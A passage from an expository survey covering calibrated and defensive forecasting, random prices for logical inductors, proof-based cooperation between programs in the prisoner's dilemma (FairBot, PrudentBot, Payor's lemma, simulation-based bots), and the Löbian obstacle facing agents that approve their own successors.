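Let R(p) be the pair of replies to a forecast p. In rounds with forecasts close to a corner p, the outcomes average about R(p), because the replies are continuous. If the algorithm is calibrated, they also average about p. So R(p) is close to p at a typical corner, and each player's strategy is a nearly optimal reply to the other's. A larger cube makes the replies smoother but further from optimal. Hazan and Kakade choose a radius of ε^(1/3). With probability above 1/2, neither player can then gain more by switching strategy than 4 times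 the bound on the calibration error plus 22dε^(1/3).

The outcomes in this proof depend on the forecasts, so the algorithm has to be leaky. In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, Peng (2025) stresses that the hardness result depends on the forecaster being deterministic. Peng's forecaster chooses at random among simple rules, each of which announces how often the outcomes occurred over some recent period. For a fixed error ε, it needs a number of days polynomial in d, with an exponent of roughly 1/ε², while earlier methods needed a number exponential in d. Fishelson and Mohri reduce the exponent to order 1/ε, and their method also works for d separate events, such as rain in d cities.

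Even with random forecasts, calibration remains hard at some levels of accuracy. Hazan and Kakade's theorem concerns errors that shrink as d grows, and Peng proves that no forecaster, random or not, can achieve ordinary calibration at such accuracies in polynomially many days. The obstacle is the number of observations, not the time needed to compute a forecast. Hazan and Kakade's theorem also does not rule out a fast deterministic forecaster for a fixed error. The clearest advantage of random forecasts is in daily computation, since Peng's forecaster needs only about d log(1/ε) steps to produce each one.

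### Defensive forecasting

Leakiness is cheap if there is only one number to forecast at a time. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer showed this in 2005 with a method called defensive forecasting, which Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, present in elementary terms. Each day the forecaster computes a continuous function S(p), which adds up its past errors, weighted by how similar the past situations and forecasts are to today's situation and the forecast p. It then chooses its forecast by three rules:

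- If S(1) is at least zero, announce 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is at most zero, announce 0.
- Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so find a point between them where S is zero, by repeated halving, and announce it.

In every case, (outcome − p) × S(p) is at most zero, whether or not it rains. This is the same inequality as before, and the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove that such a p exists. The outcome may depend on the forecast in any way. With a suitable measure of similarity, the weighted sum of the errors stays below √(2T) after T days, where the weight can be any function of the forecast that takes values between 0 and 1 and has slope at most 1. An approximate zero of S is enough, so each forecast takes only a few evaluations of S.

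The forecaster can pass many tests at once this way. For example, to be calibrated and also predict as well as the best of a family of simple formulas, it can add the corresponding measures of similarity. The tests all contribute to a single function S on a single interval, however many there are. Multidimensional fixed points become necessary when the forecaster must make several interdependent forecasts at the same time. An agent can always use repeated halving if it predicts one act, performs it and then predicts the next, but it generally can't if it has to predict ten acts at once and each depends on all ten predictions.

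The method also answers an old question in the social sciences, whether forecasts can be accurate when people react to them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that correct public forecasts exist, but did not show how to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find them efficiently, by running an online forecasting algorithm on a sample of cases and turning its outputs into a single randomized predictor. Each forecast is one number, and the result holds even if people's reaction to it is discontinuous. The predictor has to be right on average, both overall and on a chosen set of tests, but not for every exact value of the forecast.

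Calibrated forecasts can be of little use. Perdomo and Recht point out that if a forecaster repeats yesterday's weather, announcing 1 after rain and 0 after a dry day, the average forecast after T days is within 1/T of the overall frequency of rain. Calibration, like reflection, also does not select the best fixed point when forecasts affect events. Suppose that an event always has exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 1/2 leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible, while a forecast of 1 is certain to come true. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every such calibration test and still have the largest possible squared error.

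### Random prices for a logical inductor

Part of this theory applies directly to logical induction. Let y be today's prices, f(y) the trader's orders at those prices, and x the shares' eventual values. The trader's gain is then f(y) · (x − y), so the inequality that a deterministic forecaster must satisfy is the condition that today's trades make no profit under any truth assignment. Foster and Hart's map, which takes c to the permitted point nearest c + f(c), is the price map of Garrabrant and colleagues. A calibrated forecaster is in effect a market maker facing one trader, who bets that past errors will continue.

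The minimax theorem should therefore be useful here too. In Foster and Hart's version, for any bounded orders and any chosen positive amount, prices can be drawn at random so that the trader's average gain stays below that amount, whatever the shares are worth. This holds even if the trader sees the prices before ordering and its orders change discontinuously with them.

The trader from the previous section orders 0.5 − q shares of the first sentence and p − 0.5 of the second when their prices are p and q. The market can toss a coin and set both prices to $0 or both to $1, instead of searching for the fixed point at (0.5, 0.5). At $0 the trader buys half a share of the first sentence and sells half a share of the second, and at $1 it does the reverse. Whichever sentences are true, the trader's gain at one price equals its loss at the other.

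Random prices are also faster to find. Conditions of the form f(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0 are called variational inequalities, and *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) shows that finding approximate solutions is PPAD-complete. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) proves that polynomial time is enough to find a random y that satisfies the inequality on average. However, the individual prices may be poor probabilities, as in the coin-toss example. Announcing their average instead is not safe in general, because if it always worked, it would give a fast method for PPAD-complete problems.

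Random prices fail, however, for sentences about the prices themselves. Suppose the first sentence is "my price today is below 50 cents" and the second is "my price today is above 50 cents". If the coin sets both prices to $0, the first sentence is true and the second false, so the trader gains 50 cents on the half share it bought. If the coin sets both to $1, the first is false and the second true, and the trader gains 50 cents on the half share it sold, so it profits every day. The minimax theorem allows the trader's orders to depend on the drawn prices, but it doesn't allow the truth of the sentences to depend on them. The market therefore needs a fixed-point search to price ordinary mathematical sentences only if its prices must be deterministic, but it needs one for sentences about today's prices even if it randomizes.

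In other respects, calibration is only an analogy for logical induction. The forecasters in this section learn each outcome before they make the next forecast, and the proofs about them use that record at every step. A logical inductor may have to wait unpredictably long for a proof, and some sentences are never decided. Hazan and Kakade's theorem also does not transfer directly, because it concerns forecasters that reach a given accuracy in polynomial time, while logical inductors only have to become accurate in the limit.

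## Programs that cooperate by reading each other, with and without Löb's theorem

Forecasters and market makers can avoid contradiction by choosing values between 0 and 1. An agent that acts only on proofs doesn't have this option, because a proof either exists or doesn't. It avoids contradiction because its own action may be neither provable nor disprovable. Löb's theorem helps determine which proofs exist, and its best-known use in this field is to show that programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

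In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect. In the program version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then makes a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium between such programs a "program equilibrium".

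The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described it in the 1980s, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. When both players submit it, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by a single character, even if the difference has no effect on what they do.

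### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates with a program X if Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. For now, proofs can have any length. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

FairBot's behavior against itself is less obvious. Let S be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, S is equivalent to □S, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. In 1955, M. H. Löb showed that they are by proving that if a theory proves □S → S, it also proves S.

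The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and similar theories:

- Necessitation: if the theory proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- Distribution: the theory proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Internal necessitation: the theory proves □φ → □□φ.

Suppose that the theory proves □S → S. It then proves S, as follows:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ for which the theory proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → S). No other step uses the diagonal lemma.
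2. Necessitation and distribution, applied to ψ → (□ψ → S), give □ψ → (□□ψ → □S).
3. Internal necessitation gives □ψ → □□ψ, so □ψ → □S.
4. Combining this with the assumption □S → S gives □ψ → S.
5. By step 1, □ψ → S is equivalent to ψ, so the theory proves ψ.
6. By necessitation the theory proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives S.

For FairBot, the assumption □S → S is half of the definition, so Peano arithmetic proves that FairBot cooperates with itself. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this.

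The two FairBots don't need identical code to cooperate. Let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. The definitions give □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so Peano arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Barasz and colleagues note that the two programs can also use different axioms. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is inconsistent still cooperates with one that assumes it is consistent.

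*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the pair of FairBots as a Nash equilibrium. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects makes the other player's FairBot defect too, and gets $1 instead of $2.

### Evaluating agents level by level

Barasz and colleagues also found a mechanical way to work out the outcomes of such matches. It applies to modal agents, whose moves depend only on whether Peano arithmetic proves certain statements about what the opponent does against them or against simpler programs. Each agent's formula mentions the opponent only inside a box. FairBot's formula against X, for example, is □(X cooperates with FairBot).

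We evaluate these formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n. No levels lie below level 0, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Each move depends only on boxed statements, so the moves at lower levels determine the moves at the next one without circularity. The moves eventually stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the agents make.

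When two FairBots play, both cooperate at level 0 because all boxed statements are true there. Both therefore cooperate at level 1, and likewise at every later level. FairBot also cooperates at level 0 against DefectBot, which always defects. But because DefectBot defects at level 0, the statement that it provably cooperates is false from level 1 on, so FairBot defects at those levels.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get $3. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

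- Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot.

In symbols, the requirement about DefectBot is □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot). The table gives each program's move, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
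|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The added axiom matters because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. □⊥ is true at that level, so the condition ¬□⊥ excludes level 0 from PrudentBot's test of how FairBot treats DefectBot. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both of its tests, level 0 would be included, and PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and itself from level 1 on.

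As the levels rise, a boxed statement can change from true to false but never back. If no boxed statement changes between one level and the next, none will change later, so a match that involves ten boxed statements is settled by level 10. The calculation is the same kind of iteration as listing the towns reachable from Rome, and it doesn't require a search for an equilibrium.

Even sentences that negate themselves have a stable value. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is false at level 0 and true at every level above. Swapping true and false has no fixed point, but no value here has to equal its own opposite, because the box makes the value at each level depend only on values at lower levels. This is an instance of a general theorem of provability logic, the modal logic behind this method. If every mention of p in a formula is inside a box, the equation "p is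 equivalent to this formula" has exactly one solution, up to equivalence, and that solution does not contain p. For Gödel's sentence, the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that the theory is consistent. For the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, it is □S → S.

Level-by-level evaluation removes the self-reference from the calculation, but Löb's theorem is still needed to justify it. Provability logic includes the theorem as an axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Applied to the levels, this axiom is ordinary induction. If φ is true at each level whenever it is true at all lower levels, then it is true at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on. Showing that Peano arithmetic also obeys the axiom requires a proof of Löb's theorem, which only has to be done once. After that, a computer can work out any match between modal agents, and two members of Barasz's team wrote a program that does so.

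The levels also show that cooperation can depend on small differences in the agents' assumptions. Suppose an agent cooperates if Peano arithmetic is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. The consistency condition is true, but it fails at level 0, so the agent defects there. FairBot therefore defects against it from level 1 on, and the agent defects against FairBot from level 2 on, so neither ends up cooperating. Two copies of this agent also defect against each other.

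The comments on *Is there only one FairBot?* describe an agent that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with itself, and nobody can exploit it if Peano arithmetic proves only truths. PrudentBot still defects against it, because the agent cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, where PrudentBot no longer disregards such cooperation. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes this sensitivity to proof strength as a practical weakness of cooperation based on Löb's theorem. If an agent thinks two theories are both very probably sound, its choice between them should not matter much, but it can determine whether the agents cooperate.

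### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a substitute for Löb's theorem with a much simpler proof. Payor's lemma states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also gives in words, is as follows:

1. The theory proves x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. Necessitation and distribution give □x → □(□x → x).
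3. Combining this with the assumption gives □x → x.
4. Necessitation gives □(□x → x).
5. The assumption then gives x.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the proof therefore works in every normal modal logic, which is any logic with necessitation and distribution.

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses Payor's lemma to prove that a group cooperates. Let E mean that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □E mean that every member's theory proves E. Each member cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E. Critch reads □E → E as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. If every member's theory proves that the group is trustworthy, all the members cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma,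 everyone cooperates. Critch counts about six lines for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives a version for two players that is easy to follow in words. One player betrays another by defecting even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its opponent won't betray it. If A and B are the statements that Alice and Bob cooperate, and both are fair, then

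A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A).

Suppose there is a proof that Alice cooperates. Then there is also a proof that she doesn't betray Bob, since betraying him would require defecting. Bob is fair, so he cooperates. This shows that Bob never betrays Alice. This argument is itself a proof, so Alice cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does Bob.

The statement □A → B in the definition of a fair player is also true if A has no proof, so Alice would cooperate with DefectBot if she could prove that her own cooperation is unprovable. However, a theory that could prove some sentence unprovable would also prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Alice defects.

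Fair players in this sense are FairBots. If Alice cooperates, there is a proof of □A → B. Internal necessitation then gives a proof that this proof exists, and so a proof of A. Applying internal necessitation again gives a proof of □A, which together with □A → B gives a proof of B. Alice therefore cooperates only if Bob provably does. Conversely, if Bob provably cooperates, the proof of B also gives a proof of □A → B, so Alice cooperates.

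Showing that every FairBot is fair in the new sense is harder and takes Löb's theorem, as *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* acknowledges. Under the original definition, Löb's theorem is unavoidable, because it can be derived from the cooperation of FairBots without the diagonal lemma. Assume that two programs provably cooperate whenever the theory proves that each cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the other does. Let S be any sentence for which the theory proves □S → S, and take two programs that cooperate exactly when there is a proof of S. Necessitation and distribution turn □S → S into □□S → □S, and internal necessitation gives the converse, so □S and □□S are provably equivalent. Each program therefore provably cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the other does. By assumption, the theory proves that they cooperate, so it proves □S and therefore S, as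 Löb's theorem states.

Mutual cooperation through proofs therefore doesn't always require Löb's theorem, but it does when fairness is defined as □B. In a logic with only the three facts about provability, the equations A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A are consistent with both cooperation and defection, and adding Löb's theorem rules out defection. The Payor-style equations for fair players are consistent only with cooperation, even without Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* assumes that a player defects and counts the nested possible worlds needed to reach a contradiction, which is two for the Payor-style definition and four for the original.

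Payor's lemma also has a version for probabilities. Suppose □x means that the agent gives x a probability above 0.9. Distribution then fails, because probabilities of 0.91 for φ → χ and for φ guarantee only 0.82 for χ. But Payor's proof uses distribution only on a theorem, x → (□x → x), and if one statement provably implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a limited result this way. Löb's theorem has no such version, because an agent can be almost certain that its belief about x is accurate and still give x a low probability. *Comparing Payor & Löb* expresses the hope that Payor's lemma will lead to a general way of making decisions under uncertainty, but does not find one. Critch's strategy assumes that the agents already know which outcome counts as cooperation.

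### Limits on proof length

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Let FairBot-k be a program that searches all proofs of at most k symbols and defects unless one of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs might seem bound to defect against each other, because a proof that traced the opponent's whole search step by step would be far longer than k symbols, and neither program could find it.

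Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, which implies that the two programs cooperate once k is large enough. The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with added bounds on proof length. Let Sₖ mean that FairBot-k cooperates with itself, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Let g be a limit much smaller than k but much larger than the logarithm of k. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □_g ψ → Sₖ.

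Suppose ψ has a proof of at most g symbols. Adding a proof that this proof exists extends it to a proof of Sₖ. If g is small enough, the whole proof has at most k symbols, so FairBot-k finds it and cooperates. This shows □_g ψ → Sₖ, which is equivalent to ψ. The argument is the same for every large k, so a proof of ψ for a particular k needs little more than the space to write k, about log k symbols. This is less than g, so □_g ψ is true, and therefore Sₖ is too.

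The programs can cooperate because the proof reasons about the search in general instead of tracing it. The limit k only has to exceed the length needed to verify a proof of about log k symbols. Critch's result also covers differently written programs that respond to proofs of cooperation in this way, so it is much less fragile than comparing the programs' texts.

Finding the proof by blind search is still hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols. The comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* sketch bounded versions of Payor's lemma but don't work out the proof lengths.

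### Cooperating outright with a small probability

A program could simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it, which seems simpler, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a small change that solves this problem. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates with probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

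If two of these programs play each other, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain ends at each level with probability ε, so it has 1/ε levels on average. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 levels, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6%. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

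The probability p that a program cooperates is a fixed point of the map

p → ε + (1 − ε)p.

For any ε above 0, this map is a contraction whose only fixed point is p = 1. Stopping the simulation after n levels and counting unfinished programs as defecting would give a probability of cooperation of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, this is 64% after 20 levels and 99% after 90. With ε = 0, the map leaves every p unchanged and the programs never finish. The small chance of cooperating outright therefore makes the outcome mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection, as Löb's theorem does for FairBot.

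However, a defector sometimes exploits the program. Each player in this prisoner's dilemma gets $1, plus $2 if the other cooperates, minus $1 if the player itself cooperates. If a player submits a program that cooperates with probability q, its opponent cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Raising q from 0 to 1 costs the player $1 and brings in 2(1 − ε) dollars, or $1.90 if ε is 0.05. Cooperating is therefore the best reply whenever ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, DefectBot gets $1.10 on average, while a cooperative program gets $2.

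In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) stress that this program is easy to write and can deal with opponents such as large neural networks, whose behaviour may be impossible to prove anything about. But it doesn't extend directly to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, then on average it starts 1.9 new simulations, and about 600 are running after ten levels. The probability h that the whole process ends is the smallest solution of h = 0.05 + 0.95h², which is 1/19.

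Simulating one opponent chosen at random does not always help. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 units, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 units from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. To deter player 2 from defecting, player 1 has to punish player 2 and player 3 has to stop cooperating, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 started it or is responding to a defection by player 3.

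Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds T, the count of numbers before the first one below ε. If T is zero, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program on versions of the sequence with some numbers removed from the start, so that each simulated program has a smaller count. The simulations nest at most T levels deep, so the process ends. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game and respond to its whole history.

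With shared random numbers, these programs can support almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz showed to be possible with programs that compare texts. They can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the other players could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their method still works without them if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the three-player example and the prisoner's dilemma above.

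With more than two players, the programs can need much more computation. If each program repeats every simulation from scratch, n players with a count of T need (n + 1)ᵀ runs for each move, which is about a million for three players and a count of 10. If ε is 0.05, the count is 10 or more about 60% of the time.

### Requirements and costs

The methods differ more in running time and in the opponents they can handle than in the axioms they need. Löb's theorem can be proved from weak axioms, with only enough arithmetic to reason about proofs.

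| Method | What the argument uses | Opponents it can cooperate with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Comparing texts | Exact copies | One reading of the opponent's code |
| FairBot | Löb's theorem | Programs that provably cooperate | An unlimited proof search |
| Level-by-level evaluation | Löb's theorem, proved once for all matches | Modal agents with known formulas | At most one more level than there are boxed statements |
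| Payor-style fairness | Necessitation and distribution | The same programs as FairBot | An unlimited proof search |
| FairBot-k | Löb's theorem with length limits | Programs with a short proof that they cooperate | A search through exponentially many strings |
| εGroundedFairBot | A contraction | Programs that finish when simulated, even if nobody can analyse them | About 1/ε levels, and some losses to defectors |

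All of these programs rely on quining or an equivalent. CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, and FairBot needs its own text to state what it is trying to prove. εGroundedFairBot passes its text to the simulated opponent.

Barasz and colleagues describe a program, JustBot, that avoids quining itself. It cooperates with X if Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it needs only FairBot's text, which it can store as a constant. Against modal agents, it makes the same moves as FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. To avoid this, a program has to check how its opponent treats the program itself, so it needs its own text. A match's organizers could give each program its own text, as Cooper and colleagues assume, but by Kleene's recursion theorem the programs could also obtain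 it without help.

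## Whether an agent can prove its own reasoning sound

Löb's theorem helps FairBots because each needs a proof about only one match. An agent that builds a successor, or rewrites its own code, has to approve decisions it can't foresee. If it acts only on proofs, the same theorem prevents it from approving a successor that reasons as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

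### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. T might be Peano arithmetic plus a description of the world. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. For an action c that the successor might take, let φ be the sentence "c is safe", and let □φ be the sentence "T proves φ". The agent can read the successor's code, so T proves that the successor takes c only if □φ holds. To approve the successor, the agent still has to infer φ from □φ.

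The agent could prove φ itself for every possible action, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which requires an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict the choices of a much more intelligent being. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) lists "Vingean reflection" as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

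The agent could approve the successor in general terms if T proved its own soundness, that is, □φ → φ for every sentence φ. But by Löb's theorem, T proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ. If T proved all these implications, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. An agent using T could then approve any action.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥, so a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. If T proves □φ → φ, then T with the added axiom ¬φ proves that φ has no proof in T, which is equivalent to the extended theory being consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the extended theory is therefore inconsistent,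 so T proves φ.

### How much the theorem forbids

Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately, so an agent can't avoid it by demanding trust only in sentences about the safety of a few actions. T proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that it already proves. If T can't settle whether an action c is safe, it also can't prove that a successor's proof of c's safety would be correct. Asking for less trust therefore helps only if the agent has another way to handle the cases T can't settle.

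The agent can trust any proof it has seen. For each particular string t, Peano arithmetic proves "if t is a proof of φ, then φ", because it proves φ if t is such a proof and otherwise proves that t isn't one. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this explicit reflection and credits the idea to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938. An agent could therefore let its successor act if the successor first submitted each proof for inspection. However, the successor would not be independent, and the agent would have to survive to check its work.

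A limit on the length of proofs also avoids the obstacle. Suppose the successor may use only proofs of at most k symbols. For any φ, T can prove that if the successor proves φ, then φ holds, because there are only finitely many strings to check. If one of them is a proof of φ, T proves φ. If none is, T proves that the successor will not find one. Checking every string would take exponentially long, but in the 1980s Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs that no proof of up to k symbols leads to a contradiction. Their length grows at most like a fixed power of k. Pudlák also showed that it must grow at least like some smaller power of k, so an agent with a limit on its own proofs can't approve a successor with an arbitrarily larger limit.

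The obstacle also affects agents whose beliefs don't come from formal proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy Löb's conditions once the agent can consider self-referential sentences. The agent knows all theorems, draws conclusions from what it knows, and knows what it knows (introspection). In the usual logic of knowledge, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows this too, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence. The usual logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but an agent that believes this about itself ends up believing one.

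Ahrenbach proposes two alternative logics and treats introspection as the main condition that could be removed. Removing it is enough for belief but not for knowledge, as an argument that Richard Montague published in 1963 shows. Let ψ be equivalent to "the agent does not know ψ". If the agent knew ψ, ψ would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know ψ, which is equivalent to ψ, so ψ is a theorem. If the agent knows all theorems, it knows ψ, which is a contradiction. The argument never uses introspection, so even without introspection, a logic of knowledge with unrestricted self-reference must drop either the condition that everything known is true or the condition that every theorem is known. An agent that relies on proofs can't drop introspection anyway, because introspection corresponds to internal necessitation, which holds for Peano arithmetic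 and similar theories.

### Weaker successors and unspecified horizons

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ add the soundness of T₀ as axioms, let T₂ add the soundness of T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on down to T₀. Peano arithmetic also proves the soundness of any theory that has only finitely many of its axioms, so the chain could continue a little further. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would make the chain longer, but it would still end. Each agent also has to use a weaker theory than its predecessor, although people usually build successors to be more capable.

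*Tiling Agents* presents parametric polymorphism, a partial solution devised by Benya Fallenstein that lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. It also has a weakened soundness axiom for each sentence φ: if κ is above 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose each agent acts only if the theory proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. An agent that is about to build a successor can reason as follows. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only if the theory proves that its action is safe for κ steps, starting from the next step. By the axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If the current step is also safe, all κ steps are safe, so the agent can approve the successor. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument.

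The theory is consistent because its axioms are true for every value of κ. For κ = 0, the new axiom has no effect. If all the axioms are true for κ = n, then everything the theory proves is also true for κ = n, which is what the new axiom requires for κ = n + 1. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that such an agent never discovers a value of κ at which the chain has to stop.

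However, the agents can't prove that κ is above 0, since the axioms are also true when it is 0. By this argument, an agent can show only that if κ is at least 10, its successor is safe for ten steps. Someone outside the chain who knows that the theory is right for every κ can conclude that all the agents are safe at every step, but the agents can't prove this themselves.

Too much trust can also be dangerous without leading to an obvious contradiction. In their 2015 report on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox". An agent must make sure somebody eventually presses a button, and it may leave the task to its successor. If it trusts the successor completely, it reasons that the successor will act only on a proof that the button will be pressed, so it can safely wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

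Parametric polymorphism avoids this if the goal is to press the button within κ steps. When κ is 0, only pressing it immediately achieves the goal. The theory proves only what is true for every κ, so it can't prove that waiting achieves the goal.

### Theories that declare themselves consistent

A logician can extend a theory with an axiom stating that the extended theory is consistent, because the diagonal lemma lets the axiom refer to the theory that contains it. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic, the extended theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, studies arithmetics weak enough to remain consistent when such an axiom is added.

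Some of these theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product, though they can still express facts about products. Repeated multiplication produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition. Doubling the number 2 twenty times gives a number with 22 binary digits, while squaring it twenty times gives one with more than a million. The proof of Gödel's theorem builds new proofs from old ones, and a theory that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that the new proofs have code numbers.

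These theories can prove their own consistency only under a restricted method of proof, semantic tableaux, which searches systematically for a counterexample and does not use previously proved lemmas. Other theories of Willard's can prove their consistency under ordinary methods of proof, but they can't even prove that every number has a successor. Willard explains that these results are hard to extend because combined work by Pudlák, Robert Solovay, Edward Nelson, Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris shows that natural theories in which every number has a successor can't prove their own consistency under ordinary methods of proof.

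An agent would gain little from proving its own consistency, because consistency is weaker than soundness. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, one can add the false axiom that it is inconsistent, and the resulting theory is also consistent. An agent could therefore use a consistent theory and still prove that a dangerous action is safe. An axiom stating a theory's own consistency is also no evidence that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory can contain the same kind of axiom. Willard is interested in theories with such axioms for a more modest reason. People seem to need to presume, at least tentatively, that they are consistent in order to think at all, and these theories show how a formal system can include such a presumption.

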